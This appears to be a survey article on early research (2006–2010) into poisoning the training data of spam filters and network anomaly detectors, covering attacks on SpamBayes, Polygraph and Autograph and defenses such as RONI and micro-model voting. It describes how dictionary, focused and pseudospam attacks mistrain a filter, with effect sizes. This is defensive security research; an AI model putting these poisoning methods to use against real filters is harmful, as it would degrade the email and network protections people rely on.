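# Early defenses against poisoned training data in spam filters and network anomaly detectors, 2006 to 2010

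## How an attacker can mistrain a detector

In a poisoning attack, an attacker gets chosen examples into a machine-learning system's training data so that the system makes the mistakes the attacker wants. Between 2006 and 2010, security researchers showed that such attacks could work against spam filters and network intrusion detectors, and they built the first defenses. Three of these are Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how much each email damages a spam filter; micro-model voting, which looks for network traffic that appears only briefly; and ANTIDOTE, which replaces a fragile statistical method with a more robust one.

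### Training on other people's data

Early intrusion detection systems compared traffic with rules that experts wrote to describe normal behavior and intrusions. Such rules often miss new attacks, so researchers turned to systems that learn from examples. A spam filter uses messages labeled as spam or ham (legitimate email) to learn how strongly each token (a word or other character string) indicates spam. An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and raises an alarm when data departs from it.

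Many learning methods assume that future data will resemble the training data. But email and network traffic change over time, so operators retrain their detectors on recent data. In their study of the spam filter SpamBayes, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) considered an organization that retrains its filter every week or so on all the mail its users receive. That includes mail from strangers, so an attacker can get some of their own data into the training set. Nelson and colleagues called this premise the contamination assumption.

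An attacker can easily get email into a spam filter's training data. An organization that retrains on all its mail will train on the attacker's messages too. If people label the training mail by hand, they will correctly mark the attack messages as spam, and the filter will train on them with that label. Some users retrain only on the filter's mistakes, so the attacker has to write messages that the current filter misclassifies, which may still be possible. The attacker's control has limits. In the SpamBayes work, the attacker could write any message body but not the headers, and the attack mail always entered the training set as spam.

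Backbone networks are different, as *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) points out. Their training data is unlabeled, and each data point records how much traffic crossed the network's links during one time slot. An attacker can add to other people's traffic during a slot but cannot insert a new data point.

In the worst case, an attacker can mistrain a detector by controlling a small fraction of its training data. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) cites a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples can in general prevent a learner from keeping its error rate on new cases to ε or below. For a maximum error rate of 1%, that fraction is just under 1%.

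In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recalls designing an email-virus detector with colleagues at Berkeley and never considering that its training data might be malicious. That oversight led to Nelson's first project on attacks against learning algorithms.

### A classification of attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes.

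- **Influence.** A causative attack changes what the system learns by way of its training data; "poisoning attack" is another name for the same thing. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for mistakes the system already makes, as when a spammer misspells "Viagra" to get past a filter.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack produces false negatives: the detector passes something harmful. An availability attack produces so many errors that the detector becomes useless. The 2006 definition counted errors of both sorts, while the 2010 version of the classification stressed false positives, where the detector flags something legitimate.
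- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one item or a small set of items, and an indiscriminate attack a broad class. This axis is a continuum.

One of the four kinds of poisoning attack is the targeted integrity attack. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless mail reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that uses only individual words cannot distinguish the two messages, so if it has trained on the harmless message as ham, it may pass the pitch. The attack becomes indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants of the pitch and needs only one of them to get through.

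Availability attacks make a detector block legitimate messages or connections. In a targeted attack, a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a customer can send the customer spam full of the names of the rival's company, products and employees, so that the filter learns to block the bid. An indiscriminate attack might cause an intrusion detector to reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off.

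The difficulty of these four attacks depends on the setting. The watch-seller needs the filter to train on attack mail as ham, and Huang and colleagues judged it hard to trick users into labeling spam that way. An attacker can get mail into the training set as spam without tricking anyone, so the SpamBayes work concentrated on availability attacks. With unlabeled network traffic, both integrity and availability attacks may be feasible.

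### The defenses proposed in 2006

Barreno and colleagues proposed regularization, a special test set and randomization as defenses against poisoning. They described the proposals as "speculative work" and left it to future research to find out how well these defenses performed.

Regularization is a standard technique for keeping a learned rule simple. Instead of choosing the rule *f* that makes the smallest total error on the training examples, the learner minimizes

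$$\sum_i \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda J(f)$$

where ℓ is the error on one example, *J* is a penalty for complicated rules, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. With a larger λ the training data has less say in the result, and so does any poison in it. The trouble is that legitimate data loses influence as well, and the detector adapts less.

The test set would contain known intrusions, variants of them, and random points similar to them. If a newly trained detector misses a disproportionate number of the intrusions, somebody may have tampered with its training. As described, this check suits integrity attacks. A filter that had learned to block legitimate mail could still pass, since it would catch the intrusions.

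Randomization is a defense meant for targeted attacks. If the position of the line between normal and abnormal is partly random and the attacker gets poor feedback, it is harder to push the line just past a particular point. But randomness also raises the detector's ordinary error rate, and how much to use was an open problem.

### Dragging a sphere

Barreno and colleagues analyzed one attack exactly, against a deliberately simple anomaly detector. The detector takes the mean of its training data, draws a sphere of fixed radius *R* around it, and treats everything inside as normal. It retrains in rounds. As a precaution, it adds new points to the training set only if they fall within the current sphere, and it never discards old ones. The attacker wants to move the sphere until it covers an intrusion *G* that lies outside. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about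 the detector and controls every new training point.

The attacker's best choice is to place points on the sphere's boundary, where the line from the center to *G* crosses it. Points there still count as normal, so they enter the training set, and they pull the mean toward *G* as hard as any admissible point can. Suppose the attacker has placed a total of $M_{i-1}$ points before round *i* and $M_i$ after it, and that there is no other data. The new points make up a share $1 - M_{i-1}/M_i$ of the total and sit at distance *R* from the old center, so the center moves by *R* times that share. Over *T* rounds the sphere travels a distance, measured in radii, of

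$$D = T - \sum_{i=2}^{T} \frac{M_{i-1}}{M_i}$$

A single round can move the sphere by at most one radius, however many points the attacker adds. Early points also reduce the effect of later ones, because they stay in the average. An attacker with unlimited time does best by adding one point per round, in which case the *n*th point moves the center by 1/*n* of a radius. By this formula, ten points move the center about 2.9 radii in total, a hundred move it 5.2, and a thousand move it 7.5.

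Haste costs more. For an attacker who wants to move the sphere by *D* radii (more than one) in *T* rounds, the total number of points *M* must satisfy

$$M \ge \left(\frac{T-1}{T-D}\right)^{T-1}$$

and this minimum falls toward $e^{D-1}$ as the number of rounds grows. Moving the sphere five radii takes at least 3,125 points in six rounds and 199 in ten. With no limit on rounds the bound is 55.

For short distances the bound says almost nothing, since with no earlier data the first attack point moves the center a full radius. Barreno and colleagues therefore gave a second version, in which the detector starts with *N* clean points:

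$$M \ge N(e^{D} - 1)$$

If the detector has 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs at least 106 points to shift it by a tenth of a radius, about 1,700 to shift it by one radius, and about 19,000 to shift it by three radii.

So the effort grows exponentially with the distance, even for an attacker who knows everything and supplies all the new data. Nelson later called this a positive result, but the protection depends on the detector never discarding old data. That data also slows the detector's response to legitimate change, so the longer it runs, the worse it follows the drift that was the reason for retraining it. A detector trained only on the latest round's data would stay current, but under the same assumptions the attacker could move it a full radius in any direction every round with one point each time, since the rule of admitting only normal-looking points limits only the speed of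 the attack.

Nelson conceded that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker controls all the new data. In 2010, Kloft and Laskov extended the model to cover more realistic attacks and retraining policies.

### Attacks on worm-signature generators

The sphere was meant only as an illustration. In the same year, two other groups attacked systems that researchers had proposed for real use against worms, which are programs that spread between machines on their own. A filter can stop a worm if it has a signature, a pattern that identifies the worm's traffic. Writing signatures by hand was too slow for a fast outbreak, so several groups had designed systems to generate them automatically.

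In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked a system they had introduced in *Polygraph* (2005). Polygraph generates signatures for polymorphic worms, which vary their content with every infection. One of its learning methods builds the signature from all the tokens that the captured samples share. The attacker adds useless tokens to the worm, and the signature then requires them. When the attacker drops one of these tokens, the worm passes the filter until the system captures a sample without it and issues a new signature, at which point the attacker drops another.

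Newsome and colleagues modeled this with 400 extra tokens, a million vulnerable machines and a defender who could distribute each new signature instantly. Polygraph stopped the worm after 4,990 infections, about half a percent of the vulnerable machines, when the worm didn't use the extra tokens, but the worm infected 330,000 machines when it did.

Newsome and colleagues' attack on Polygraph's other main method, a Bayesian learner similar to those in spam filters, is harder to defend against. This learner scores each token by how much more often it appears in worms than in innocent traffic, then combines the scores. The attacker picks a group of tokens that occur together in a small part of innocent traffic, perhaps 5%, and puts a random selection of them into each copy of the worm. The learner then scores these tokens as signs of a worm. Innocent requests that contain the whole group score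 higher than the worm, which contains only some of it. Wherever the defender sets the threshold, the filter either blocks those innocent requests or lets every copy of the worm through, and collecting more samples doesn't help. Newsome and colleagues expected the same attack to work on spam filters, for instance with spam that uses wording from job offers.

In the basic form of both attacks, every sample the attacker supplied was a real worm with the correct label, so checking the labels would have found no errors.

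Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, made Kim and Karp's (2004) signature generator, Autograph, block its own network's legitimate traffic. Autograph first picks out machines that behave as if infected, chiefly by scanning the network, and then derives blocking rules, called signatures, from what those machines send. The attacker scans the network to look infected, then sends packets that imitate legitimate requests for some service, and Autograph learns a rule that blocks the service. Chung and Mok argued in a follow-up that more advanced versions of the attack work even if each new signature is checked against a store of normal traffic before use, as long as normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

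None of these attacks happened in the wild. Newsome and colleagues noted that no automatic signature generator was widely used yet, and their infection figures come from a model. But they ran the extra-token attack against Polygraph's actual algorithm with a real web server exploit, and the signatures failed about as often as the researchers' formulas predicted.

### Removing data or resisting it

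In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues divided defenses against poisoning into two strategies. One, called data sanitization, is to remove malicious data from the training set before training the final model. RONI and micro-model voting are examples. The defender can keep the same learning method but needs some way to tell poison from ordinary data, and the worm attacks show that wrong labels are not a reliable way to do so.

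ANTIDOTE follows the other strategy, which is to keep all the data and use an estimator that bad data cannot move far. This idea comes from robust statistics. If nine readings are 10 and one is 1,000, the mean is 109 but the median is still 10. An estimator's breakdown point is the share of bad data at which an attacker can push the estimate to any value. A single unrestricted point is enough to do this to the mean, while the median requires half the data. A related measure, the influence function, describes how much contamination affects the estimate, and a robust method keeps that effect bounded. But methods hardened against the worst case generally do somewhat less well on average.

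Which strategy is practical depends partly on how the poisoned data enters the training set. A spam filter's operator can delete an attacker's email without losing any other data. Measurements of traffic volume, however, combine the attacker's packets with everyone else's in a single total, so an operator who discards a suspect time slot also loses the data on legitimate traffic in that slot.

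## Judging a message by the harm it does: SpamBayes and RONI

SpamBayes had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues chose to attack it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* because it relies on machine learning alone. The Thunderbird email program, BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm, although SpamAssassin combines it with hand-written rules.

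RONI, which came out of this work, trains a small copy of the filter with and without a suspect message and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. Whether this works depends on how much one message can change the filter, which depends on how SpamBayes scores words.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes records which tokens appear in each training email and ignores their order and repetition. For each token *w*, it compares how common the token is in spam and in ham:

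$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of those that contain *w*. A token scores 1 if it has appeared only in spam and 0 if it has appeared only in ham.

This raw score is unreliable for rare tokens, since a word that appeared once, in a spam, would score 1. SpamBayes therefore mixes the raw score with a neutral starting value *x*:

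$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

*N(w)* is the number of training emails that contain the token, and *s* sets how much the starting value counts. With the defaults, *x* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the word that appeared once scores 0.75. This smoothing also prevents an easy attack. As Nelson points out, a token found only in ham would otherwise score exactly 0, and because the filter multiplies token scores together, a spammer could get a message through by including one such token.

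To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them using Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent statistical tests:

$$S = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln f(w)\Big), \qquad H = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln (1-f(w))\Big), \qquad I = \frac{1 + S - H}{2}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens used and $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. High token scores push *S* toward 1 and low ones push *H* toward 1, so the message score *I* runs from 0 for clear ham to 1 for clear spam. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if *I* is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues treated ham marked unsure as nearly as bad as ham marked spam, because a user who has to search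 through a pile of unsure mail gains little from the filter.

Suppose SpamBayes has trained on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam emails. A word that appeared in 20 of the ham and none of the spam scores about 0.02, which is strong evidence of ham. An attacker then gets 101 emails containing that word into the training set, all labeled as spam. They make up about 1% of the set, but they raise the word's score to about 0.83. The same attack on a word that appeared in 1,000 ham emails would raise its score to only about 0.09.

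Rare words are the weak point because a few attack emails can outnumber the legitimate emails that contain them. A word that SpamBayes has never seen scores 0.5, so the filter ignores it, but a single attack email raises the score to 0.75. But each rare word appears in few future messages, so the attacker needs to include many rare words.

### Dictionary, focused and pseudospam attacks

Adding a word to an attack email does not change the scores of its other words, and raising a word's score almost never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Nelson and colleagues therefore concluded that the best attack email contains every token that the victim's future mail might contain. An attacker who knows only the victim's language can approximate this by including a whole dictionary, while one who wants to block a particular message needs only the words in that message.

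The first of these is the dictionary attack, an indiscriminate availability attack. To test it, Nelson and colleagues drew training sets of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection based on Enron's email. They added attack emails containing the 90,000 most frequent words in a set of Usenet postings. With 101 attack emails, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of ham.

Nelson later got 37% with the same list, 19% with only the 25,000 most frequent Usenet words, and 18% with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The shorter Usenet list did as well as the dictionary with a quarter of the words because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in email. When Nelson simulated an attack email containing every possible token, the figure was 96%.

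The attacker's 1% is a share of messages, and the attack emails were very long. At 2% of messages, the 90,000-word attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the clean training set, and the English dictionary attack contained 7 times as many. At 1%, either attack would still have contained more than three times as many tokens as the clean set.

The focused attack is much more compact. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guessed some of the words in each. With 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of a target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. Nelson and colleagues described the 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time.

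Nelson's later experiments showed a stronger effect. Each target email had more than 100 tokens, and the attacker knew an exact share of its words, whereas in the earlier experiments that share varied by chance. When the attacker knew half the words and added 101 attack emails to a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes marked the target as spam or unsure more than 90% of the time.

Both attacks use mail that users correctly label as spam. If users accept some of the attacker's mail as ham, the attacker can also run an integrity attack, which Nelson called pseudospam. The attacker sends harmless text, such as a newspaper article, with headers like those of the spam that will follow. Because the message advertises nothing, some users won't mark it as spam, and the filter then learns to treat those headers as signs of ham.

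Without the attack, SpamBayes failed to mark about 10% of the attacker's later spam as spam. The figure rose above 80% when the attacker controlled 1% of the training set. Nelson also tested the case where users do label the pseudospam as spam, and SpamBayes then missed more of the ordinary spam, up to nearly 15%.

### Rejecting messages that damage the filter

In the first version of RONI, Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the mail available for training. They trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on those 20 plus the suspect email, then compared how many validation messages each got wrong. They did this with five random samples and averaged the results.

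The test is sensitive because the training set is tiny. One email among 10,000 hardly changes a filter, but when the training set has only 20 messages, many of the words in the validation mail don't appear in it. Adding one dictionary email raises the scores of all such words it contains from 0.5, where the filter ignores them, to 0.75.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and on 15 emails from each of seven dictionary attacks. Of the roughly 25 ham messages in the validation set, every dictionary email reduced the number correctly classified by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cutoff between those two numbers catches every attack email and flags no ordinary spam.

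That was a small trial, and a defender who has never seen the attack would not know where the gap lies. The 2010 version, which Barreno and colleagues and Nelson both describe, sets the cutoff by measuring the effect of ordinary messages:

1. Start with about 1,000 messages with known labels, half of them spam. Set aside 25 ham and 25 spam as a calibration set.
2. From the other 950, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages.
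3. For each suspect message, train a filter on each training set with and without the suspect. On the matching quiz set, measure the change in the number of ham messages classified correctly, and the same for spam. Average each change over the three pairs.
4. Do the same for every message in the calibration set.
5. Reject the suspect if either of its average changes is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

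In symbols, with Δ for the average change and *C* for the calibration set, RONI rejects a message if

$$\Delta_{\text{suspect}} < \operatorname{median}(\Delta_C) - 3\,\operatorname{sd}(\Delta_C)$$

for either ham or spam.

With no attack, RONI wrongly rejected 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of spam. That is about ten times what this cutoff would reject if the changes followed a bell curve, so a fair number of ordinary messages do unusual damage in tests of this size. After they were removed, SpamBayes correctly classified 95% of ham, down from 97%, and 87% of spam, up from 80%. Nelson suggested that some ordinary emails confuse the filter more than they help it.

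The table gives Nelson's results for training inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack emails at 1%. Each figure is the share of messages that SpamBayes still recognized as ham, measured on the targeted messages for focused attacks and on all test ham otherwise.

| Attack | Ham classified correctly without RONI | Ham classified correctly with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every possible token | 4.6% | 95% |
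| Dictionary, Usenet words | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, English dictionary | 66% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 30% of words guessed | 30% | 36% |
| Focused, 50% of words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI rejected every dictionary email. Each one shifted the error rate by more than five standard deviations from the calibration median, so the exact cutoff hardly mattered.

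The focused attack mostly succeeded anyway. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues had found that RONI could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. They explained that RONI measures harm to mail the defender already has, while a focused attack harms a message that has not arrived yet. If a contractor poisons the filter against a rival's bid, the names in that bid may not appear in any quiz message.

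Nelson's larger experiment confirmed this, although RONI did reject 7% of attack emails when the attacker guessed a tenth of the target's words and 25% when the attacker knew them all. An attack email that contains more of the target's words overlaps more with other people's mail, so its damage is easier to detect. Even with 25% of the attack emails rejected, SpamBayes misclassified about four in five targets.

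Nelson reported no test of RONI against pseudospam. RONI would probably do badly there too, because pseudospam had little effect on mail other than the attacker's own.

### Adjusting the thresholds or limiting the tokens

Nelson and colleagues also tried a defense that keeps the attack emails and changes the cutoffs for ham and spam. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both, but if spam still tends to score higher than ham, new cutoffs might separate them.

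This dynamic threshold defense trains a filter on half the training set and uses it to score the other half. For any possible threshold *t*, it then calculates

$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)}$$

where $N_{S,<}(t)$ is the number of spam messages that score below *t* and $N_{H,>}(t)$ is the number of ham messages that score above it. So *g* is the share of missed spam among all the errors that a single cutoff at *t* would make, and it rises as *t* does. The defense puts the lower threshold where *g* is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. A second variant uses 0.10 and 0.90.

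With these thresholds, SpamBayes never marked ham as spam under the dictionary attacks and marked only a moderate amount of it as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack emails made up 1% of the inbox. The user would keep the legitimate mail but would have to sort it from the spam by hand. RONI avoided this problem by removing the attack emails before they could affect the scores.

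Mason (2008), a reader of the 2008 paper, suggested another idea in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list. The filter could limit the number of tokens it learns from each message. Mason had seen no spammers use attacks like those in the paper in the four years since a technical report described something very similar, but thought RONI might be worth implementing against less targeted attacks.

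A token limit would force an attacker to send many more emails in a dictionary attack. Fewer than 1% of the ham messages in Nelson's data had more than 5,000 tokens. With a limit of 5,000, an attacker would need about 1,800 emails to deliver the 90,000-word list 101 times, or about 15% of the resulting training set. Delivering the 25,000-word list as many times would take only about 500 emails. Nelson considered filtering by size and warned that the collection had lost many of its attachments, so real mail may be longer.

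Between 2006 and 2010, Nelson's colleagues received emails that contained long strings of words and no sales pitch. Nelson thought these might be real attacks on their filters, but had not seen enough of them to poison a large provider's filter.

### Trusted mail and repeated training

RONI needs messages the defender knows are clean and correctly labeled. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, object that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect, and that a defender with plenty of it can train on it alone.

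This objection has some force for SpamBayes, because 1,000 ordinary messages were enough to train a usable filter. But email changes, and a filter trained only on an organization's trusted messages will become outdated. RONI lets the filter learn from new mail that nobody has checked for poison. The trusted messages also age, though, and Barreno and colleagues warned that RONI may reject a new type of spam because it looks more like the old ham than the old spam. Koh and colleagues considered it an open question whether a defender with a small trusted set can stop attackers without rejecting unfamiliar but legitimate data.

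The test would be weaker without trusted mail. If 1% of the mail is poison, a random training set of 100 messages has a 63% chance of containing at least one attack email. That email would damage the filter before RONI added the suspect message, so the suspect message would appear to do less harm.

The other objection is that training filters for every candidate takes a long time. In Barreno and colleagues' experiments, RONI increased training time by two orders of magnitude. Their code was not optimized, however, and it repeatedly trained complete filters. SpamBayes only counts tokens, so it learns the same thing whether it trains on messages together or one at a time. An efficient version could therefore train each small filter once and update its counts for each suspect, though it would still have to reclassify 300 quiz messages per suspect.

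Many other learning systems have no such shortcut. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, considered using RONI on a neural network that classifies images, but did not run it. They found that RONI would require training more than 50,000 networks for each cutoff they wanted to try.

### Attackers who plan for the defense

The experiments of 2008 and 2010 did not test RONI against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it. Koh and colleagues argue that tests of this kind can give defenders a false sense of security. They designed attacks to evade five other data sanitization defenses, all of which remove training points that look unusual. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%. RONI measures damage rather than unusualness, so this result does not apply to it directly. But RONI also examines points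 one at a time, and an attacker can spread the damage over many points that each do little.

Suciu and colleagues tested RONI against poison of this sort. Their targeted attack used correctly labeled examples and limited the harm each one did alone. They also changed RONI to work without a trusted set and to lower its cutoff in stages. On a detector of Android malware, RONI often ran out of time, and in the 97 successful attacks where it finished, it found none of the poison. It also found none on a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, and it consistently timed out on a third system, which predicts data breaches.

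This was a harder test than the original RONI faced, because the attacker knew everything about the system and the defender had no trusted data. Nelson and colleagues had already reported that RONI missed targeted attacks, and Suciu and colleagues showed that this weakness extends beyond spam filters.

They also proposed a targeted variant, tRONI, for a defender who has found a specific misclassified item and knows its correct label. It trains classifiers on small subsets of the training data, chosen so that each classifier labels the item correctly. It then adds one training example at a time and rejects the example if too many of the classifiers switch to the wrong label. tRONI measures harm to the target itself, which addresses the reason RONI missed focused attacks.

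tRONI reversed 15% of the successful attacks on the malware detector, 20% on the breach predictor and 40% on the exploit predictor. But it removed so much useful data from the exploit predictor that performance fell to about two-thirds of its original level. tRONI can also only help after someone notices the mistake, and a customer who never sees a rival's bid may not know that anything is missing.

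## Judging traffic by how rarely it appears: micro-model voting

RONI depends on about a thousand messages that somebody has already checked. Nobody can check network traffic this way, since one busy web server may receive four million packets in three weeks. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues worked on anomaly detectors that inspect the content of packets, which they called sensors. A sensor trains on whatever its site receives and treats all of it as normal. Some of that traffic consists of attacks, so the sensor learns them and later lets similar ones through. This can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause it deliberately by sending an exploit while the sensor is training, which is an integrity attack.

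Over a long enough record of traffic, ordinary requests keep recurring, while any one attack appears for a few hours and then stops. Cretu and colleagues therefore trained many small models, called micro-models, each on a few hours of traffic, and discarded the packets that too many of them classified as abnormal. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues had already outlined the method and named this kind of defense in a 2007 workshop paper, *Data Sanitization*.

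### How a sensor learns an attack

Cretu and colleagues tested two sensors built at Columbia University, Anagram and Payl. *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), a thesis by the first author of both papers, describes how they work. Anagram cuts each training packet into short overlapping strings of bytes, called n-grams, and stores them all. It scores a new packet by the share of its n-grams that are not in the store. If the training data contains even one copy of an exploit, Anagram misses later copies because their n-grams are already stored. Making Anagram more sensitive adds false alarms without catching those copies.

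Payl instead records how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length and raises an alarm when a packet's byte frequencies differ too much from the average. An attack whose bytes resemble the site's usual mix can escape Payl even if the training data is clean.

Micro-model voting works with either sensor, since it only requires the sensor to label each packet normal or abnormal. It does assume that attacks are brief. Cretu and colleagues argued that a worm outbreak is usually short, because defenders patch or disconnect the infected machines. They conceded that the assumption may fail during a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server, or while a fast worm such as Slammer is spreading.

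### Slicing and voting

With the settings that worked best in their tests, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Cut 300 hours of traffic into 100 slices of three hours.
2. Train the sensor separately on each slice, which gives micro-models $M_1$ to $M_{100}$.
3. Take the next 100 hours of traffic and test every packet $P_j$ against every micro-model. Set $L_{j,i}$ to 1 if $M_i$ finds the packet abnormal and to 0 if it finds it normal.
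4. Give each packet a score, the weighted share of micro-models that found it abnormal:

$$\text{SCORE}(P_j) = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_{j,i}, \qquad W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

5. Put the packet in the sanitized set if its score is at most a threshold *V*, and in the abnormal set otherwise.
6. Train the sensor once on each set. The sanitized model then guards the site, and the abnormal model is a record of what the vote rejected.

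The weight $w_i$ is either the same for every micro-model or equal to the number of packets in its slice. Weighting by packets worked slightly better. The separate 100 hours in step 3 are for operators who cannot store 300 hours of raw traffic but can store the micro-models, which take up much less space. An operator with enough storage can run the vote on the original slices.

A micro-model that trained on an attack will call that attack normal. If the weights are equal, the vote removes an attack only when

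$$1 - V > N_p$$

where $N_p$ is the share of micro-models that the attack has poisoned. Suppose there are 100 micro-models and *V* is 0.35. An attack that appeared in 10 slices gets 90 abnormal votes, so its score is 0.90 and the vote removes it. An attack that appeared in 70 slices gets only 30 abnormal votes. Its score of 0.30 is below the threshold, and it goes into the sanitized set as normal traffic. The attacker needs to reach 65 slices.

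A lower threshold would make this harder, but it would also discard more legitimate traffic. Even at 0.35, a request that a server receives only between midnight and 3 a.m. would appear in one slice out of eight. If the other micro-models classified it as abnormal, its score would be about 0.88 and the vote would remove it. Cretu and colleagues wanted to remove some rare but harmless data, such as the random strings in web cookies, because it doesn't show how the site normally behaves. But removing rare legitimate traffic from the training data leads to a false alarm whenever that traffic returns.

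Slice length involves a similar compromise. Short slices confine an attack to fewer hours but may hold too little traffic to train a usable model. Voting also requires many slices. Anagram's false positive rate on one host fell from 99% with a single three-hour micro-model to 0.09% with all 100.

### Results on three servers

Cretu and colleagues collected 500 hours of traffic from each of three servers in Columbia's computer science department. One hosted the department's website (www), one led to students' home pages (www1), and one ran mailing lists (lists). They tested on the last 100 hours, then swapped the final two 100-hour blocks as a check. The table gives average results.

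| Sensor and host | Detection without sanitization | Detection with sanitization | False positives without sanitization | False positives with sanitization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
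| Payl, lists | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

For comparison, they gave Anagram a model of known attacks built from the rules of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system. That raised its detection rate to only 17–20%.

False positives rose in every case except Payl on the mailing-list server. There, Payl had learned a bad average for packets of one length, which caused most of its false alarms. The vote discarded those packets, and Payl then used the average for a nearby length.

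Even a low false positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. The www1 test traffic had about 775,000 packets, of which 99 were attacks. Anagram detected all 99 and raised 776 false alarms. Payl, with a false positive rate of 6.64%, would raise about 51,000 false alarms while detecting 76 attacks.

Cretu and colleagues answered that no human needs to look at these alarms. They proposed sending each suspicious packet to a shadow sensor, a copy of the server with heavy instrumentation that processes the packet and reports whether it causes a real attack. A legitimate request that raises an alarm then arrives late but still gets an answer. If the shadow sensor takes *O* times as long as the ordinary server and the false positive rate is *f*, the average response time grows by a factor of

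$$(1 - f) + O f$$

They estimated that one such system would be 44 times slower than an ordinary server. The average response on www1 would take 4% longer with Anagram but nearly four times as long with Payl, so the arrangement is practical only with a precise sensor. A shadow sensor also detects only the classes of attack its instrumentation covers.

The detection rates rest on narrow evidence, because all the attack packets in the recorded traffic came from four families of attacks on phpBB, a program for running web forums. The 100% means that Anagram recovered its ability to detect these families after training on traffic that contained them. Cretu and colleagues acknowledged this limit and noted that nobody can know every attack in a real traffic record. They also injected several well-known worms, including CodeRed, and both sensors detected all of them after sanitization.

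They had also picked the value of *V* between 0.15 and 0.45 that gave the best detection. An operator who doesn't know which packets are attacks could not choose it this way.

### Setting the threshold automatically

Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating* (2009), removed the need for this knowledge. Their system sets both the slice length and the threshold from unlabeled traffic.

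To set the slice length, the system checks every ten minutes what share of the n-grams seen so far in the slice are new. The share starts high and then levels off. When it does, the system ends the slice and starts another. Slices averaged about 2 hours and 20 minutes on www1 and lists.

For the threshold, let *P(V)* be the number of packets that pass the vote at threshold *V*. Packets that every micro-model accepts pass at any threshold, so the system considers only the disputed ones:

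$$p(V) = \frac{P(V) - P(0)}{P(1) - P(0)}$$

*p(V)* is the share of disputed packets that pass at threshold *V*. The system picks the *V* at which *p(V)* − *V* is largest, which gives a low threshold that still keeps most of the disputed traffic. If no value stands out, the micro-models cannot separate normal from abnormal packets well, and the system can warn the operator.

The rule chose 0.35 for www1 and 0.02 for lists, the mailing-list server, so a packet on lists needed 98% of the weighted vote to pass. Fully automatic Anagram, which needs no labels, matched the hand-tuned version on lists. It did slightly worse on www1, detecting 92.92% of attack packets instead of 100%, with false positives of 0.16% instead of 0.10%. The traffic contained the same four attack families, so these results are weak evidence about other attacks.

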